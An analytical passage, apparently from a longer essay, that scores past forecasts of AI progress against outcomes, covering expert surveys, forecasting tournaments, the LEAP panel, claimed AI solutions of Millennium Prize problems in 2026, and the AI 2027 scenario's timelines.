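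AI Impacts also asked about a harder task, solving an open problem of the same class as the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven unsolved problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Todd reports that the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. That was 30 years away, the interval in Platt's law, but AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

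The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts who make regular forecasts, was less far off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance below 30% and another quarter above 81%. LEAP's criterion was easier to meet than the AI Impacts one because it also counted substantial help to a human mathematician.

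Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, gave a solution only a 7% chance by December 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86, while the median LEAP forecast scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. The difference comes mostly from the deadlines. A constant chance of 6% a year adds up to 1 − 0.94^15, or about 60%, over 15 years. At that rate, the median panelist would have given a solution by the end of 2027 a chance of perhaps 14%, not much higher than Todd's. A forecast with a distant deadline can score well even if the event comes 14 years early, but it would have done little to help anyone decide whether to prepare now.

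Forecasts of benchmark scores were also too low. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought AI would reach 90%, the level at which Murphy and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated. Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

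Todd attributes part of this error to treating exponential growth as linear. When scores are low and growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects an equal step to take the score from 10% to only 12% will forecast progress that is far too slow. Todd had also been unsure whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the slower and faster trends, but the faster trend continued.

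### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point at which some quantity such as speed grows without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, its core shrinking as it spins faster. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

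According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumors on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, and decided to try an unreleased model on all the open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model had been in training only since late August. The company began with about 100 copies working as agents and increased the number to 10,000. They found the proof in about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. As with ChatGPT, the people with the best information misjudged their own product, in this case only days before the result.

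The rumors came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and had made a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster objected that OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It also acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations, a related problem, came first.

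The dispute bears on who deserves credit, and perhaps on how much of the idea came from the model, but it matters less for the forecasts. Two teams using AI were making major progress in the same area within weeks of each other, so a solution in 2026 did not depend on one company's decision the way ChatGPT's release did.

By October, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, according to Todd. Luck cannot easily explain so many solutions, though it might have explained a single famous proof.

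On November 20, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, "working with Claude" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a standard estimate, and many mathematicians considered his conjecture the most important open question in their field. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

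The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and no readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Lean can confirm that each step follows from the previous ones, but people still have to check that the final theorem is the one they wanted. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day.

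People contributed more to the Riemann proof than to the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI's agents worked largely on their own on Navier–Stokes once someone had chosen the problems. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, starting from a simpler setting in which two ideas might work together, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A strict reader might therefore count the Riemann proof only toward LEAP's question, which allowed for substantial help. The Navier–Stokes proof also meets the stricter wording of the 2024 survey, and came 28 years before the median date.

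### Known answers and new proofs

Few people expected AI to solve open problems soon, even though FrontierMath scores had been rising quickly since 2025. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between finding an answer that someone already knows and having a new insight.

There were good reasons to think so. The person who writes a benchmark problem has already solved it, so an expert can solve it with known methods in a reasonable time. With an open problem, the conjecture may be false, the necessary methods may not exist, and good mathematicians have already tried whatever looked promising. Benchmarks also tend to check only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning.

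Long proofs are also harder because every step has to be right. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step argument correctly in about 37% of attempts, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. It will complete a 1,000-step argument correctly in about one attempt in 23,000. On this view, a model could do very well on problems that take days and still have almost no chance of solving problems that have resisted experts for decades.

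The calculation fails if something catches the mistakes. When a model works in Lean, Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the model can try another. Thousands of agents can also explore different approaches and check one another's work. This probably helps explain why AI moved so quickly from benchmarks to open problems, but formal checking can't fully explain it, since OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof before translating it into Lean.

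Forecasters who thought open problems would be much harder for AI than benchmark problems were probably right. By September the best AI score on FrontierMath was 94%, but when OpenAI tried its new model on all six open Millennium problems that month, it announced a solution to only one. The comparison is loose, because the Millennium problems are far harder than most open problems. The forecasters were wrong, however, to assume that this difficulty meant a long wait, because mathematicians have thousands of open problems and a model that fails on most of them can still solve hundreds.

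Mathematics may be a poor guide to HLMI for a related reason. A computer can check a proof, and a failed attempt uses only computing time, while many other jobs offer neither advantage. The 2016 respondents, whose forecasts for proving theorems were decades too late, expected AI to fold laundry as well as people by around 2021, and it still could not in 2023. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the tasks that take longest to automate. The mathematics results should bring that date forward only to the extent that the same abilities carry over to those tasks or help researchers automate them.

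## Forecasting tournaments and panels, 2021 to 2026

AI Impacts paid researchers to answer its surveys, regardless of accuracy. Other organizers have offered money for accurate forecasts, recruited people with good forecasting records, or asked about narrower outcomes with fixed deadlines. Four such exercises since 2021 now have enough results to score.

Three of them relied partly on superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run in the 2010s by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Murphy and colleagues make clear that this record comes from geopolitical questions, so it was uncertain how well the skill would carry over to AI.

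### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to their accuracy. Participants predicted the best score that any model would have on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, or about $80 per participant, with 60 to 70 participants.

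The two most important benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high school students, and computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school to professional level. The best AI scores at the start were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
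|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The actual scores on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. But Google happened to publish Minerva, the model that raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50%, on the day the question closed. If the deadline had been June 29, the same MATH forecast would have been too high.

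Low pay doesn't seem to explain the error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. However, Hypermind's software limited how wide a range participants could enter, which may have made some of them look more confident than they were.

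Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress than the contestants did. After the first results, he registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) wrote that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better still. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

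He suggests that experts improved because they were now writing down probabilities with some reward for accuracy, whereas the expert opinions he had heard a year earlier came from hallway conversations. The people who choose to register forecasts may also be better informed, and two questions are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

In a 2023 review for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper concluded that language models really had surprised experts. Besides the contest and the AI Impacts surveys, they cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told a Senate hearing that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years off. The anecdotes are weaker evidence than the scores, since people who saw the progress coming have less reason to talk about it.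 The most useful part of the review was its forecast that experts would soon be surprised again, because they were badly underestimating how much companies would spend on training.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That warning drew on the largest forecasting tournament yet held on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or future. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, put 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organizers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

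By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
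| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected an Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. It came less than three years after the tournament closed, about five years earlier than even the median expert had expected.

But over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Worse forecasts on other subjects offset the experts' advantage on AI. Climate experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide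 from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. AI and climate specialists both expected more from their own technology than outsiders did, but this made only the AI specialists more accurate. Their better scores on AI may therefore be due as much to enthusiasm for the technology as to a better understanding of it.

Individual participants' forecasts were also no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which these methods work well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

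Discussion did not always improve the forecasts. The experts started with much higher estimates of what the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost, then lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. Both groups ended up predicting between about $100 million and $180 million, while Cotra expected a billion-dollar run by 2025. On questions like this, people who knew more may have changed their minds in the wrong direction because the superforecasters had a good general record.

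Superforecasters build their skill by making many predictions and learning quickly which were wrong. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that too few questions about the distant future resolve in time for anyone to learn from them. The tournament's long-range AI forecasts have this problem. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave 9%. The institute found no relation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use that accuracy to judge whose forecasts for the century to believe.

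### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, the project AI Digest asked the public to forecast a single year. It drew 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, and ranked them afterward. They were an unusual group. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If excitement about AI inflates forecasts, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

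| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI analyzed the results and considered the benchmark forecasts mostly right. That assessment is fair for RE-Bench and FrontierMath but a little generous for OSWorld. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close before the winning score rose from 66.3% to 72.6%. Cybench was the clear failure. Some participants underestimated the models because they expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, which would invite scrutiny.

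The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger its models posed. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, but only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many participants had doubted that models could give much practical help to people without expert training. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

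The participants made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualized revenue is the current rate of income scaled up to a full year.) Cotra, who finished third overall, predicted about $17 billion. The participants also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but only about 0.6% did.

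Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect rapid gains on them and still think AGI is distant.

### LEAP's design and first results

The expert panel LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, asks the same people new questions roughly every month for three years. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Keeping the same panel lets the institute tell whether a forecast changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered, which was not possible with the AI Impacts surveys.

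Its forecasts of benchmark scores outside mathematics were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of that report noted that the test contained only 15 problems. The previous four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than that total. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in six. The score may therefore exaggerate the improvement, though the forecasting question will still resolve at 33% or higher. Todd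 gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, possibly on a different set of problems, since the site keeps changing them.

Panelists also underestimated METR's time horizon. When they answered, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the longest task that a model could complete with 80% success was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or six to nine months at METR's two estimates of the doubling time.

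Revenue again exceeded the forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists thought that workers would be using AI for 4% of their tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. LEAP had given a baseline of about 4.1% of work hours for November 2024, so the typical panelist seems to have expected no growth in a year. The panelists were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

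LEAP's members even underestimated AI at forecasting. In a wave published in February 2026, their median dates for AI to beat superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark ran from 2028 to 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). That summer the institute, which runs the benchmark, judged that the best models had probably matched superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The forecast was about beating superforecasters, not matching them, so it hasn't strictly failed, but the remaining gap is small.

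### The panel's date for AGI

In spring 2026 the institute asked panelists about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

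Experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050 only on the condition that it arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore closer to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if one draws a straight line between the published dates. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

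This was the first time LEAP had asked for AGI dates in this form, so the answers can't show how far opinion had moved. But LEAP did repeat a question about AI's likely impact by 2040, which panelists rated in mid-2025 and again in 2026 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Superforecasters had been the more skeptical group in 2022, but by 2026 they had moved further than the experts and gave earlier dates for both AGI and the eight-hour time horizon.

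Later waves asked about consequences that nobody can score for a long time. In the ninth wave, experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 was more likely than not, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The tenth covered possible benefits, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

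### A vote share reported as a probability

In its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The forecasts were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid. They became LEAP's most widely quoted early result, but were quoted as the probabilities experts gave to each scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate almost certain to win.

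Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be obviously rapid. The panelist expects 95% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if that happens, and 5% otherwise. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23%. A second panelist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Both answer 23%, though the second thinks there is no chance of rapid progress.

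Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's designers, at first defended the wording by arguing that nobody can objectively measure which scenario came true, and that a vote gives the organizers something to score and reward. But the institute later changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its 2026 question about AGI also depends on the panel's opinion, but avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

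Bouchard's other complaint, that the choices may have nudged people toward higher expectations, is harder to settle. Even the slow scenario had AI completing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots loading dishwashers in some homes. No scenario had progress stalling. Murphy replied that "best match" would cover anything slower, and that other people had complained that AI could already do what the slow scenario described. Wording can matter this much. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. If LEAP's scenarios did push forecasts upward, though, the panel's real expectations were even further below what happened.

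### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because they fell halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began around 2024. The LEAP panel's median forecast for time horizons was also closer to the slower trend. It went from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the 255 days left in 2026, which requires a doubling every 216 days. That was below both the 3.7 hours implied by METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days and the 5.8 hours implied by its more recent one of 131 days.

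Forecasters had reasonable grounds to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, for which companies had previously used little computing power. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing budgets, companies could no longer increase it so quickly, so the post's author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. A forecaster who accepted this argument but expected the slowdown a year too early would have forecast too low, as the panel did.

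Outdated baselines caused other errors. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had already reached 50%, but many of them seem not to have known. AI Digest gave its participants a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's figure from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for roughly two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

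Many people also misjudge how benchmark scores rise. A score can't go below zero or above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again at the top. Log-odds turn that curve into something closer to a straight line:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. L is −3.89 at 2% and −3.18 at 4%, an increase of 0.71. Adding the same 0.71 to the log-odds of a 10% score, −2.20, gives −1.48, which converts back to 18.5%. This is why going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to nearly 20%. The same step takes a score of 50% to 67%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

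The mistake can make forecasts too high as well as too low. Some AI Digest participants expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep climbing steeply from 72%, the best score after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Reaching their median forecast of 88% required an increase of 1.06 in log-odds, but the actual increase was 0.51.

It does not explain the most famous miss, however. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted MATH scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the four years, which is close to a straight line in log-odds, so they had the shape right. But they expected the log-odds to rise by 0.67 in the first year, and the actual rise was 2.61. Adjusting the shape of the curve would not have closed that gap. The following year the log-odds of the record score rose by only 0.82, not much more than they had expected for a normal year.

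### Bias or a few correlated surprises

The low forecasts for the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were not separate failures, because the same improvements in language models raised all four results. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to 1 in 500. If they always rose together, the chance of all four could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Those are still poor forecasts, but the occurrence of an event given an 8.6% chance is far from proof that the forecasting method was broken.

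The exercises overlap in the same way. Minerva made forecasts wrong in both Steinhardt's contest and the first stage of the tournament, and the faster trend since 2024 affected the outcomes of nearly all LEAP's questions about benchmarks and revenue. If there were four independent tests, and unbiased forecasters were equally likely to guess too high or too low on each, all four would err in the same direction one time in eight. Counting all four as underestimates also means including the AI Digest survey, whose participants were close on two benchmarks and too high on a third.

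Better evidence for bias is that forecasters kept underestimating progress after being warned. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's results as a reason not to underestimate future progress, but the superforecasters' forecasts as a group were still far too low. LEAP's panelists had the tournament's results available from September 2025, yet that November and December they predicted a coding score that a model more than doubled within weeks. Cotra had written about expert surprise since 2023 and was among the most accurate forecasters of 2025, but by March 2026 Cotra had found January's forecast of time horizons too low. By the summer Cotra was rechecking ten other predictions five months early, because one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, appeared to have failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that this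 case was more ambiguous on inspection.

These results best fit a limited bias toward underestimation, found in quantities that were growing exponentially, such as revenue and time horizons, and in benchmarks with low scores. Forecasters were too high on public concern and on resistance to altered images, and about right on employment. Making every AI forecast more aggressive would therefore correct the underestimates but make the other forecasts worse. Nardo (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, arguing that the people with the best records on AI earned them largely by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that politics and culture have no such lines. Predicting whether a government will pass a law before a capability arrives requires both kinds of forecast.

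## The AI 2027 scenario and other dated predictions of AGI

LEAP's panelists could give a date for AGI without explaining how it would come about. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario that describes in detail how AGI could arrive. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming early in 2027. Its research then speeds up so much that by the end of the year it has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at all intellectual work. AI 2027 also gives figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power at earlier points, so people can check the scenario before its final date.

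### How the authors reached 2027

The dates depend on a forecast of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined this as AI that does the company's coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

Their first method extended METR's time horizon. In March 2025 the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, and the authors assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten work-years, or 20,000 hours. With steady doubling, the wait is

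T = d × log2(H / H0)

Here d is the doubling time, H0 the starting horizon and H the required one. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, which gives the spring of 2031. METR's data also supported a doubling time of 3.5 months, based on models since 2024, which would give the end of 2029, or 7 months, based on the whole period since 2019, which would give the autumn of 2034. Each month added to the doubling time delays the date by 16 months.

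Jurkovic thought a horizon of a month and a half would be enough, but even that would not be reached until the end of 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic got earlier dates partly by allowing for growth faster than exponential, which Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. They assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, so all future doublings, however many there are, would fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. AI would then reach Lifland's ten-year horizon after 37 months and Jurkovic's month and a half after 29. A speed-up seen in only a few models is weak support for this assumption, though they also argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

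The second method began with RE-Bench, the machine learning research benchmark. The forecasters expected AI to match the best humans on it in about 2026. They then estimated how much longer AI would need to handle large codebases, work without automatic feedback and meet the other demands of a real job. Lifland's median estimates add up to about 42 months at the pace of progress in 2024.

AI would shorten the wait by helping with the research. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. Algorithms account for about half of progress in this model and compute for the rest, so overall progress would be 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5, or 4.75 times as fast. If the pace rises exponentially from 1 to m as AI closes the gaps, a gap of G months takes

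T = G × (1 − 1/m) / ln m

With m at 4.75, the 42 months shrink to 21. Lifland's 80% range for the speed-up in algorithms was 2.5 to 40, which gives 32 months at the low end of the range and 13 at the high end.

Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the second method and reached a median of 2032, against 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, they endorse the method itself. Their estimates of the gaps add up to about 75 months. The largest disagreement is over work without automatic feedback, a gap on which nobody had good data in 2025. They allowed 18 months for it, and Lifland allowed six.

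Lifland also revised the model within weeks of publication. The revision delayed the first method's median by 18 months and the second's by 15. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research accounted for 13 of the 18 months.

### The most likely year and the median

AI 2027 is set in that year because its authors' models made it one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive, although their median estimate was later. In Lifland's original run of the second method, the most likely year was 2027, but the median, the date by which a superhuman coder had an even chance of existing, was December 2028.

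The most likely year and the median differ because the forecast is lopsided. A superhuman coder cannot arrive before the present but could take decades, and Lifland's 80% range ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 8% to 2029, and spreads the other half over later years. The most likely year is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029, but the forecaster still sees an 80% chance that the coder will not arrive in 2027.

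The difference caused confusion in January 2026, when several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the date. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with new medians, some of which used Lifland's assumptions instead of Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to December 2030. The project concedes that it had not displayed its medians prominently, and many readers will naturally take the year in a title as the prediction.

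### Grading the scenario

The authors grade the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with its timeline. A score of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

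The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that AI progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than the forecasters had expected, largely because they had overestimated how much it helped at the start. However, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, above the predicted $18 billion.

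The 65% figure is an average across categories. Over individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which would otherwise have dominated the average.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Revenue was much further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario predicted revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

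To turn the pace into a new date, the authors stretch the original schedule. At 75% of the pace, an AI that could replace a company's programmers, which the scenario had around the start of 2027, would arrive at

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.6

or mid-2027. But this assumes that the rest of the scenario will slow in the same proportion. The predictions graded so far mostly concern trends that were already under way. None of them tests the boldest claim, that automated programming leads to superintelligence within a year.

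The scenario was less accurate about politics and competition. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and public concern about AI had barely risen in the survey the authors had chosen to track. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 they estimated the lead was two months or less.

### Revisions in both directions

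Kokotajlo and Lifland have published past estimates that show how their median dates for AGI have changed. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
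| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

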